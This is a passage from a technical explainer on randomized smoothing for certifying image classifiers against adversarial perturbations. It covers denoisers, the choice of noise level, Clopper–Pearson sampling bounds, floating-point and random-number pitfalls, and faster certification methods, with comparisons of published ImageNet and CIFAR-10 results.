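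Training becomes much slower, because an attack with ten steps and two noisy copies adds twenty forward and backward passes for every training image. The developer also has to tune the size of the attack. Certification time stays the same. In the ImageNet comparison in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), this training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 27% at radius 2.0.

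Other methods train the network for the same goal more directly. MACER, which trains the network to enlarge the certified radius, reached 57% and 25% in that comparison. Consistency regularisation, which penalises the network for giving different answers on noisy copies of the same input, reached 50% and 24%, with standard accuracy of only 55%.

### Placing a denoiser before an unchanged network

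A team that can't or doesn't want to retrain its network can instead add a denoiser that removes the noise before the network sees the image. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model, so the certificate applies without any change to the theorem.

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed training a denoiser to clean up each noisy image before it reaches the classifier. They tried training it to reproduce the clean pixels and training it to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The second worked better, but certified accuracy on ImageNet was still poor, at 33% for radius 0.5.

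Two years later, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. During training, such a model sees mixtures of the form

√ᾱ · image + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and ᾱ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the steps go on. Dividing by √ᾱ leaves the image plus noise of standard deviation √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ). The method picks the step at which this equals σ. For σ = 0.5 that is ᾱ = 0.8, so the system multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8 ≈ 0.89, runs the diffusion model once to predict the noise, subtracts the prediction and rescales. If the diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, as many do, σ has to be doubled before looking up the step.

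One denoising pass is usually better than many. Running the full chain of steps is slower, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) explains that each additional step also adds randomness and lowers accuracy on clean images. A majority vote over several denoised versions recovers some certified accuracy but takes much more computing time.

Lei and colleagues put these options side by side on ImageNet:

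| Preparation | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | Samples | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed model | 56.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s |
| Diffusion denoiser, several steps, five votes | 64.6 | 38.4 | 18.4 | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s |
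| Their own single network | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s |

The times are not directly comparable because the diffusion rows use a tenth as many samples as the others. The one-step denoiser takes about 29 times as long per noisy copy as a noise-trained network.

The method in the last row doesn't run a denoiser at certification, because it trains one network to do both jobs. Lei and colleagues first train the network to produce matching internal representations for a noisier and a less noisy version of the same picture, then fine-tune it on labels separately for each σ. However, the developer has to train a new model from scratch.

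A denoiser also leaves errors in the images it passes to the classifier. Its output equals the original image plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, so the errors grow with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tune the classifier to handle these errors. They draw random noise, adjust it by a gradient step so that the denoised image misleads the classifier, and train on that image. With an unchanged classifier, they certified 62% of images at radius 0.5 and 13% at radius 3.0. Fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images raised these figures to 68% and 22%, and fine-tuning on the adjusted images raised them to 74% and 29%.

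Lei and colleagues find diffusion denoisers weak at large radii, while Hedayatnia and colleagues find that they do best there. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 39.6% for adversarial training, 23.0% for a diffusion denoiser with an unchanged classifier, and 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The weakness seems to come mostly from the unadapted classifier, which helps to explain the apparent disagreement. A team that puts a denoiser before a network it cannot modify should expect modest results at large radii.

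### How far the results have moved since 2019

The experiment by Lei and colleagues is the closest match to the 2019 one, with 500 ImageNet images, 100,000 samples and the same confidence level. Their certified accuracy was 64.0% at radius 0.5, up from 49% in 2019, and 32.6% at radius 2.0, up from 19%.

Hedayatnia and colleagues report even higher figures, 74% at radius 0.5 and 40% at radius 2.0, but from only 100 images, so the true value behind the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The gain at radius 3.0, from 12% in 2019 to 29%, is still too large to be chance.

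Some of the progress comes from bigger networks rather than better smoothing. Sun and colleagues used one-step diffusion with a 305-million-parameter classifier and certified 52.4% at radius 1.0, while Lei and colleagues used the same technique with a smaller classifier and certified 41.4%.

The baselines also need checking. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) lists plain smoothing on ImageNet at 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% for radii of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Cohen and colleagues reported almost the same values at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The radii appear to have been halved, which makes the new method's lead over plain smoothing look larger than it is.

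### Larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues show that σ can grow with image size. This matters because the radius formula doesn't include the number of pixels, so a fixed radius of 0.5 may mean less in a larger image. Suppose a base model averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels and classifies the resulting smaller image. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can carry twice the noise without changing the classifier's input, which doubles the certified radius.

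This removes the disadvantage of higher resolution but doesn't make the larger image more robust per pixel. A perturbation with twice the norm, spread evenly over four times as many values, changes each value by the same amount.

The argument also assumes that the smaller image keeps enough detail for the task. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks reduces a pedestrian 20 pixels tall to 5 pixels. A higher-resolution camera helps if it puts more pixels on the same pedestrian, but a wider view only adds pixels elsewhere.

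### Limits for the ℓ∞ norm

Many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one value, instead of the ℓ2 norm. If every one of d values may change by ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach ε√d. A Gaussian certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 224-by-224 colour image and R = 0.5, this ℓ∞ radius is about a third of one brightness step.

Other noise distributions don't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius at a fixed noise level shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a broad family of distributions that add independent noise to each value. Blum and colleagues proved, also in 2020, that any distribution able to certify a given ℓ∞ radius for every base model needs noise that grows with √d in nearly all pixels.

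Researchers often test ℓ∞ robustness at 8 brightness steps out of 255. On a 1,024-by-1,024 colour image, this requires an ℓ2 radius of about 56. Even if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, σ has to be about 24, or 24 times the range from black to white. Averaging 32-by-32 blocks would reduce the noise to 0.75, at which networks can still classify CIFAR-10 images with some success. So the theorems don't rule out a useful certificate for images that are still recognizable at 32 by 32 pixels, but a street scene loses too much detail at that size.

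Both theorems apply to certificates that must hold for every base model and use only its answers under noise. They do not cover Lipschitz and layer-by-layer methods, which use knowledge of the network's internals. The theorems show that smoothing cannot prove that a model is hard to attack in the ℓ∞ norm when images are large, though a smoothed model may still be hard to attack. They place no such limit on ℓ2 certificates.

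### A procedure for choosing σ

1. Fix the radius r that the application needs, on pixel values from 0 to 1 and at the resolution where the noise enters. Many networks normalise their inputs first. If normalisation divides by 0.25, noise of 0.5 added afterwards is only 0.125 on the pixel scale, and the radius shrinks with it.

2. Try values of σ between r/3 and r. In the 2019 ImageNet results the best σ was always between a third and a half of the radius, and on the smaller CIFAR-10 images it was closer to r. Cohen and colleagues tested only a few levels, so these are starting points. Anything below r/3.8 is useless with 100,000 samples at a failure probability of 0.001.

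3. Prepare a base model for each candidate, by noise training, adversarial training or a denoiser set to that σ. Some newer methods avoid noise training altogether.

4. Compare the candidates on validation images, looking at certified accuracy at r and at standard accuracy. For r = 1.0, the 2019 figures favour σ = 0.50 over σ = 1.00 on both counts, by 37% to 33% and by 57% to 44%. Rough estimates will do at this stage. Sun and colleagues used only 100 samples per image to find the best σ for training their selector, with little loss.

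5. Fix σ and the model, then certify a separate set of test images with new noise and the full number of samples.

The last step needs separate data because the best score in a comparison is partly due to luck. Suppose three values of σ each have a true certified accuracy of 50%, and a developer measures each on a different set of 100 images. The highest of the three scores will be about 54% on average. Using the same images for all three reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

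Certifying each test image at several σ and keeping the largest radius is also wrong. This makes σ depend on the input without the safeguard that Sun and colleagues add, and each σ tried is another chance of a false certificate.

Driving data should be split by whole journey, and preferably also by place. Consecutive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so a random split would put almost the same picture in both sets.

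## Estimating the radius by Monte Carlo sampling

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) needs p_A, the probability that the base model gives its top label, A, to a noisy copy of the input. This is the share of the Gaussian noise distribution that lies in the region where the network returns A. For a deep network, nobody can compute this share exactly. The region's boundary depends on millions of network weights, and no formula gives the share inside it. A grid is also impractical, because a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, and only two points per dimension would already make 2^150,528 points.

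Random sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method, avoids this problem. Each noisy copy independently gets label A with probability p_A, so the number of copies labelled A follows a binomial distribution. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of copies, not the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues built two procedures on these counts. PREDICT returns the smoothed model's label, and CERTIFY returns a label with a radius.

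### PREDICT

1. Draw n noisy copies of the input, run the base model on each and count the votes for every label.
2. Find the two labels with the most votes.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as theirs if both labels were equally likely.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and all votes going to two labels, PREDICT returns a label only if the split is at least 67 to 33. The probability in line 3 is 0.0009 at that split and 0.0018 at 66 to 34, where PREDICT abstains.

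PREDICT returns a label other than the smoothed model's true answer with probability at most α. Line 3 uses a two-sided test because the procedure identifies the leading label from the same votes it tests. Hung and Fithian proved in 2019 that a two-sided test is sufficient for any number of labels.

PREDICT is fairly fast but gives no radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000 copies.

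### CERTIFY

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most frequent label.
2. Set those votes aside. Draw n new copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the label from line 1. Call this count k.
3. From k, n and α, calculate a lower confidence bound p_L, a number that lies below the label's true probability with confidence 1 − α.
4. If p_L is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_L). Otherwise abstain.

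The first sample can be small because a wrong guess in line 1 rarely leads to a false certificate. A label without a true majority will almost never get a lower bound above one half, so CERTIFY abstains and the input goes uncertified. The second sample has to be large because it determines the radius.

Line 4 uses the two-way form of the radius. This shrinks the certified radius only slightly, because most of the remaining probability usually goes to one runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues found. The procedure has hardly changed since 2019. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (short codes that identify near-copies of an image), still treats drawing two separate samples as standard practice.

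### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The usual choice for line 3 is a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. To find it, start with a low value of p and calculate the probability that n trials with success probability p give k or more successes. Then raise p until this probability reaches α. The value at that point is p_L, so

P(Binomial(n, p_L) ≥ k) = α.

For any p below p_L, the probability of a count of k or more is below α. The bound can therefore exceed the true probability only if the count falls in an upper tail whose probability is at most α. Software usually computes p_L as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, with p_L = 0 when k = 0. Many library functions return a two-sided interval by default, which splits the error between its ends, so Cohen and colleagues pass 2α to the function and keep the lower end.

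Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign", with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The lower bound is p_L = 0.943. Since Φ⁻¹(0.943) ≈ 1.58, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.79.

The raw frequency of 0.95 would give a radius of 0.82, but this radius is not certified. In about half of all runs, the raw frequency is above the true probability, which makes the calculated radius too large.

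The table shows what happens when 95% of the copies agree and only the number of copies changes.

| Copies | Agreeing | Lower bound | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.845 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.925 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 0.943 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 0.948 | 0.81 |

The gap between the bound and the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies. The last row takes ten times as much computing as the one above it and adds 0.02 to the radius. For an input like this one, 10,000 copies are plenty.

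Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that the Clopper–Pearson interval's true error rate is usually below α, although no interval computed from the count alone can be shorter. Many textbooks call the interval exact, which is misleading. The count can take only n + 1 values, so there are n + 1 possible bounds, and the error rate can equal α at only a few values of the true probability.

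### Why the counting sample must be new

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a label chosen before the votes are counted. If the same votes are used to choose the label and estimate its probability, the chosen label will tend to be one whose count came out too high.

If a base model gives two labels almost equal probabilities, the true radius is practically zero. For either label alone, the chance of a lower bound above one half is at most 0.1%. If CERTIFY picked the leading label from the same votes it used to compute the bound, a high enough count for either label would produce a false certificate, and the chance of one would rise to as much as 0.2%.

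For single labels, reusing the sample raises the rate of false certificates by at most about this factor of two, because no more than two labels can have a probability close to one half. For a chosen set of labels, the rate can reach nearly 100%. Suppose a base model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 1%, and a developer draws 10,000 noisy copies and chooses the fifty labels with the most votes. Any fifty labels have a true probability of exactly one half, so no positive radius is valid. But the chosen fifty will have about 54% of the votes in this sample, because they were selected for having the most. The lower bound is then about 0.524 and the radius about 0.06σ, so practically every run produces a false certificate. On a new sample, the same fifty labels get about 50% of the votes, and CERTIFY abstains in at least 99.9% of runs.

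In the earlier street-scene example, "car" had a probability of only 0.45, so the two-way form gave no radius. A separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability would give one, but the votes also determine which label is the runner-up, so the bounds for all labels have to hold at once. Delattre and colleagues therefore divide α by the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and 100,000 copies, the radius for "car" is then about 0.055, compared with 0.065 from the exact probabilities. They show with a counterexample that dividing α by only two is not enough, and they criticise earlier work, including Voráček's, for misallocating α in computing the radius with a separate runner-up. The criticism does not apply to the single bound in CERTIFY. Delattre and colleagues' method uses the first sample to put the rare labels into one group, so α has to be divided among only a few groups.

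Adding copies until the result looks good also breaks the guarantee. Voráček points out that a developer who finds 100,000 copies insufficient cannot simply test again, because the first test has used up all of α. Ten attempts at α = 0.001 have up to a 1% chance of producing at least one false certificate. Trying several random seeds and keeping the largest radius has the same problem. A developer who expects to make ten attempts can give each one a tenth of α, and some estimators that need less computation are designed to allow repeated checks of the votes.

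A good rule for any smoothing certificate is to fix the event to be certified, the noise levels and the stopping rule before sampling starts, as Khilji and colleagues do when certifying a system that acts over many steps.

### The sampling ceiling

Even if the base model returns the same label everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite, a finite sample certifies only a finite radius. When all n copies agree, k = n, and the probability of n successes in n trials is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives p_L = α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

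R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 the values are:

| Copies | α^(1/n) | Ceiling | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before. A million copies give 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 copies, but the formula gives about 218,000, and 24 million for 5σ. The radius grows slowly because the lower bound on the probability falls short of 1 by about 6.9/n, and the tail of a Gaussian thins out so quickly that even a very small shortfall corresponds to only a moderate distance.

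Near the ceiling, the radius is sensitive to even a few dissenting votes. One dissenting vote among 100,000 lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.74σ, and ten lower it to 3.49σ. Choosing σ so that the required radius lies just under the ceiling is therefore unwise.

At the ceiling, certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero, as in the earlier ImageNet table. Voráček makes this drop less abrupt with a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses one extra random number to choose a point between neighbouring bounds. Its error rate is exactly α, and no other valid bound is better on average. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the typical ceiling rises from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ. However, when all copies agree, one run in a thousand returns an infinite radius. This keeps the long-run error rate at α, but nobody should accept such a certificate for a particular image, so the ordinary bound is the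 better choice for a safety argument.

### What the failure probability covers

A smoothing certificate is partly empirical because CERTIFY uses samples to estimate the label's probability at the original input. It uses them only for this estimate and, unlike adversarial training, doesn't test any perturbations. A mathematical proof then guarantees that if p_L is below the true probability, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed model's answer.

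For a fixed image and model, the failure probability α bounds the chance that the random noise in a run of CERTIFY leads to a false certificate. Voráček stresses that confidence intervals give no guarantee for an individual result after the fact. Once CERTIFY has returned a radius for a photograph, the certificate is either true or false, and "99.9%" describes how often the procedure avoids false ones.

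The share of false certificates among those issued can be much larger than α. Suppose a developer runs CERTIFY on 10,000 images with α = 0.1% and wants a radius of 0.5, which only 100 of the images truly have. If all 100 are certified and each of the other 9,900 has the full 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the developer gets about 110 certificates, of which about 10 are false. This is an extreme case, because the chance is close to 0.1% only for images whose true radius is just under 0.5 and is much smaller for the rest.

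False certificates usually overstate the radius only slightly. If the true probability is 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the radius from the two-way form is 0.82. With 10,000 copies, CERTIFY returns a larger value in at most one run in a thousand, and a value above 0.85 in fewer than one in a million.

A smaller α also reduces the radius only slightly. In the worked example, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces it from 0.79 to 0.77. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depends on α.

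### From one image to a test set and a drive

The true certified accuracy of a smoothed model depends on exact radii, which can't be determined by sampling. Researchers instead report the share of images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues call this approximate certified accuracy because a few of the certificates may be false.

They also give a correction. If CERTIFY succeeds on a share Y/m of m test images, the true certified accuracy on those images is, with confidence 1 − ρ, at least

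(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

With 500 images and α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers the paper's result at radius 0.5 from 49% to about 48%. The paper treats this difference as negligible and reports the uncorrected figures. The choice of test images matters more. If the 500 images are a random sample, the result for the whole collection could easily be four points higher or lower.

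A drive produces far more images than a test set contains. At 30 frames per second, an hour of video has 108,000 frames. With α = 0.001 per frame, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 108. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 63% after 1,000 frames. A claim such as "every certificate from this drive is true" therefore needs a much smaller α for each frame.

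The simplest multiple-testing correction divides α by the number of frames. To keep the chance of any false certificate in the hour below 0.1%, each frame gets a failure probability of about 9 in a billion. This lowers the radius in the worked example from 0.79 to 0.76 and the ceiling for 100,000 copies from 3.81σ to 3.56σ. The loss is small, but the computation takes far too long for live use. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019, an hour of video would take about four and a half months on one graphics card.

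Khilji and colleagues avoid a separate chance of error at every step by treating a whole trajectory as one sample. They run the system many times under noise, count the runs in which the desired event occurs, and apply a single Clopper–Pearson bound to that count. The runs must be independent, but steps within a run can depend on each other. The bound covers the probability of the event over the whole trajectory and does not give a radius for each frame.

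### When the procedure abstains

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstains on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The smoothed model misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies raises the share of correct answers by 4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 7.

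Leaving abstentions out of the statistics makes a model look better than it is. In the first row, it would raise accuracy from 65% to 74%. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about private data, counts abstentions when it reports certified radii, because suppressing them would overstate the guarantee. In its attack tests, however, it makes the model always return a label, since an attack that fails only because the model refuses to answer is little evidence of the protection smoothing gives.

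An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately. The certificate guarantees that label A stays the most probable within the radius, but its lead may become tiny. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius can leave A with just over half the votes and a single rival with just under half. The certificate still holds because it applies to the exact smoothed model, but PREDICT relies on a sample and will usually abstain when the two labels are this close.

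Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label keeps a clear lead. If PREDICT needs a probability of at least m to return the label reliably, the earlier bounds give a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_L) − Φ⁻¹(m)).

With 100 copies at prediction time, m has to be about 0.77 for PREDICT to return the label at least 99% of the time. In the worked example, this reduces the radius from 0.79 to 0.42. With 1,000 copies the radius is 0.68, and with 10,000 it is 0.75. A radius certified from a large sample therefore overstates how far a vehicle that predicts from a small one will reliably return the label. If abstention is dangerous, the developer should state how many copies the vehicle will use and calculate the radius for that number.

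### Rounding errors and faulty random numbers

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and perfect Gaussian noise. A computer provides neither, because it stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the sum of a pixel value and a noise value. In theory, the distributions of noisy versions of two nearly identical images overlap almost completely. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that after rounding they may have almost no values in common, so the votes for one image may give no information about the other. They constructed a model that received a radius of 1.26 even though the smoothed answer was different at a distance of about 0.8. Taking more samples doesn't fix this problem, because α covers only sampling error.

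Rounding made no substantial difference on the ordinary image classifiers they tested. The danger they see is that a manufacturer could exploit the flaw to obtain false certificates on a known test set. Their remedy draws each noisy pixel value directly from a Gaussian rounded to whole brightness steps. It uses random integers and probabilities calculated to high precision, so there is no uncontrolled rounding. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies were within 0.4 points of the usual ones.

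The new sampling is slow if every image gets its own noise. With 10,000 copies per ImageNet photograph, the time per certificate rose from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Drawing the noise once and reusing it for all images reduced the time to 8.67 seconds. Each certificate remains valid on its own, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw can produce false certificates for many similar frames. The correction for certified accuracy above no longer applies because it assumes independent runs, but dividing α by the number of frames still works. The noise must also stay secret from anyone who can choose the inputs, because the guarantee assumes that the input doesn't depend on the noise.

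Voráček and Hein also mention that the base model's answer to one noisy copy must not depend on the copies before it. A tracking network that carries information from frame to frame must therefore start from the same state for every copy.

The random-number generator is a separate weak point. Computers produce pseudorandom numbers with deterministic formulas and then convert them into Gaussian noise. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) found that a defective or tampered generator can make certified radii too large or too small, by up to a factor of 81. A radius that is too large leads users to trust a prediction that an attacker can change, while one that is too small makes them discard a sound prediction or waste computing time on more samples.

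The standard test suite from NIST, the American standards institute, did not detect the tampering at its default settings. It examines the raw bits, while smoothing depends on the distribution of the final noise. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the noise itself for normality and want NIST to update its guidelines for safety-critical machine learning. Voráček and Hein's integer method still needs such checks because it assumes a source of fair random bits.

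## Certifying with fewer samples

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph from 100,000 noisy copies, or about 1.1 milliseconds per run of the network. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, enough for about 30 copies on the same graphics card. Even if the network gave all 30 the same label, the largest radius they could certify at σ = 0.5 would be 0.41, and there would be no time left to choose the label from a separate sample.

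A developer who certifies a test set offline can accept this running time. At 110 seconds each, 500 photographs take about 15 hours on one card, and the work is easy to split among several. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 photographs takes over 1,500 hours. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) point out in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that the developer has to repeat the work whenever the network changes.

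Certificates computed offline cover only the test images. To check whether the current frame has a certificate, a vehicle must compute one on board within the planner's time limit. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound can do this without sampling, but a smoothed model needs a faster certification method. Some of these methods reduce only the certified radius, while others weaken the guarantee itself.

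### Smaller fixed samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer noisy copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any sample size fixed in advance, so the certificate keeps its confidence level and only the radius shrinks. Seferis and colleagues measured how much it shrinks on the networks that Cohen and colleagues released, with α = 0.001. The table gives the average certified radius for some of their settings.

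| Images and noise level | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

In these rows, cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the average radius by 13% to 17% on CIFAR-10 and by 24% to 30% on ImageNet. Cutting it to 100 reduces the radius by about half on both. The hundredfold reduction in samples in the paper's title, with a loss of about 20%, therefore fits a cut from 100,000 to 1,000 copies on CIFAR-10, but the loss on ImageNet is larger. Seferis and colleagues also report a 50% loss on ImageNet from 100,000 to 100 copies, although their own averages already show a loss of 51% to 56% from 10,000 to 100.

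They derive a rule of thumb for how much of the certified radius is lost to limited sampling. With n noisy copies of an image, the lower bound on the label's probability p lies about z√(p(1 − p)/n) below p, where z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. Converting this bound into a radius and averaging over images with p above 0.8 gives a relative loss of roughly 1.64·z/√n at any noise level, compared with unlimited sampling. The loss is 5% for 10,000 copies, 16% for 1,000 and 51% for 100. The rule underestimates the loss for images on which nearly every copy gets the same label, because the number of copies caps the radius that can be certified, and this cap falls by 23% between 10,000 and 1,000 copies. The cap probably explains much of the larger loss on ImageNet.

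An average radius can mislead a developer who needs one particular radius. With σ = 0.5, 1,000 copies can never certify a radius of 1.5, however robust the model is. Below the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify, the loss in certified accuracy is milder. Seferis and colleagues show that this loss is at most about z/√n if the label probabilities are spread evenly between one half and 1. That is 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies and 31 for 100. The losses they measured were smaller.

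Their procedure uses the same sample to choose the label and count its votes, which can double the rate of false certificates. They also suggest drawing 100 copies and extrapolating to the radius that a larger sample would give. The extrapolation helps a developer decide whether more sampling is worthwhile, but only the radius computed from the 100 copies is certified.

### Stopping as soon as the votes are clear

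A fixed sample size wastes computation on images that need far fewer copies than others. If the application needs a radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the label's probability must be at least 0.841. When every copy agrees, 40 copies are enough to certify this at α = 0.001. Checking the Clopper–Pearson bound repeatedly during sampling would break its guarantee, but a sequential bound holds at every sample size at once, so the developer can stop sampling as soon as the votes are clear enough.

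One way to build such a bound is to treat the test as a game of chance. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the label's probability is above 0.841. Each copy that agrees multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.841 ≈ 1.13, and each copy that disagrees multiplies it by 0.05/0.159 ≈ 0.32. If the true probability is 0.841, the average multiplier is 1, and if it is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, so the procedure can check after every copy and certify the radius as soon as the stake reaches 1,000.

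If the true probability is 0.95, this takes about 120 copies on average. If it is 0.85, barely above the requirement, this takes about 24,000 even with multipliers tuned to that value. The saving is large only in clear cases, so a vehicle would have to limit the number of copies and treat the frame as uncertified when it reaches that limit.

Voráček's sequential method uses bets of this kind. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that the method cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 changed by half a percentage point or less. No other speedup this large leaves both the radius and the per-image guarantee nearly intact. However, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 750 frames in 25 seconds.

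The number of copies saved depends heavily on the stopping rule. Park and colleagues tested a rule that stops when more copies would enlarge the radius by less than about 1%, and it still used 7,281 of 10,000 copies on average on CIFAR-10. They then compute an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at the sample size where the rule stops. Because the votes determine that size, the stated confidence no longer strictly holds.

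### Replacing noisy copies with a calculation

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing runs the network once, on the original image, and calculates how noise would affect the output.

1. Run the network and record its features, which are the values that enter the last layer, and the resulting class scores.
2. Calculate how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. Treat the features as if they changed at this constant rate however large the noise is.
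3. Under this assumption, Gaussian noise on the pixels produces approximately Gaussian class scores. Calculate their mean and variance, with an allowance for uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
4. Replace the Gaussian distribution of scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A formula known as the Laplace bridge gives its parameters from the mean and variance of each score and ignores correlations between scores.
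5. Draw 100,000 lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the leading class has the highest value. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count and convert it into a radius with the usual formula.

The draws in the last step are cheap because each is a list of ten numbers for CIFAR-10, and none of them requires a run of the network. On a data-centre graphics card, the time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The gains were larger on small devices:

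| Device and network | Ordinary smoothing | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28× |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267× |

All four rows are for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. The 494-fold speedup is for a small network on a hobbyist computer, and 1.4 seconds is still about 42 frames of video.

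The paper's own results contradict its claim that the method keeps the formal guarantee of smoothing. The paper reports 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without noise. An image counts towards this figure only if the method's calculated lower bound on the probability of the correct label under noise is above one half. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 real noisy copies of each image found a probability above one half for only 8.4% of images, on a network trained in the same way. With that many copies, the sampling error is well under one percentage point. If both methods used the same network, as the comparison implies, the lower bound must be wrong on about three quarters of the test images.

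The error can enter at several steps, including the linear approximation in step 2. This approximation is accurate for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical norm of about 28, when the maximum distance between any two images is about 55. A network that was never trained on noise can behave quite differently that far from the original image, and the approximation cannot detect this because it uses only the slope at the original image.

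The paper proves a bound on the error in step 4, where the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Gaussian. The theorem assumes that the scores vary little under noise, and it contains a constant that the procedure never calculates. The proof also uses Dirichlet parameters that match both the mean and the full covariance, which is impossible in general with one parameter per class. Step 5 does not subtract the approximation error from the lower bound, so the 99.9% confidence level covers only the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour.

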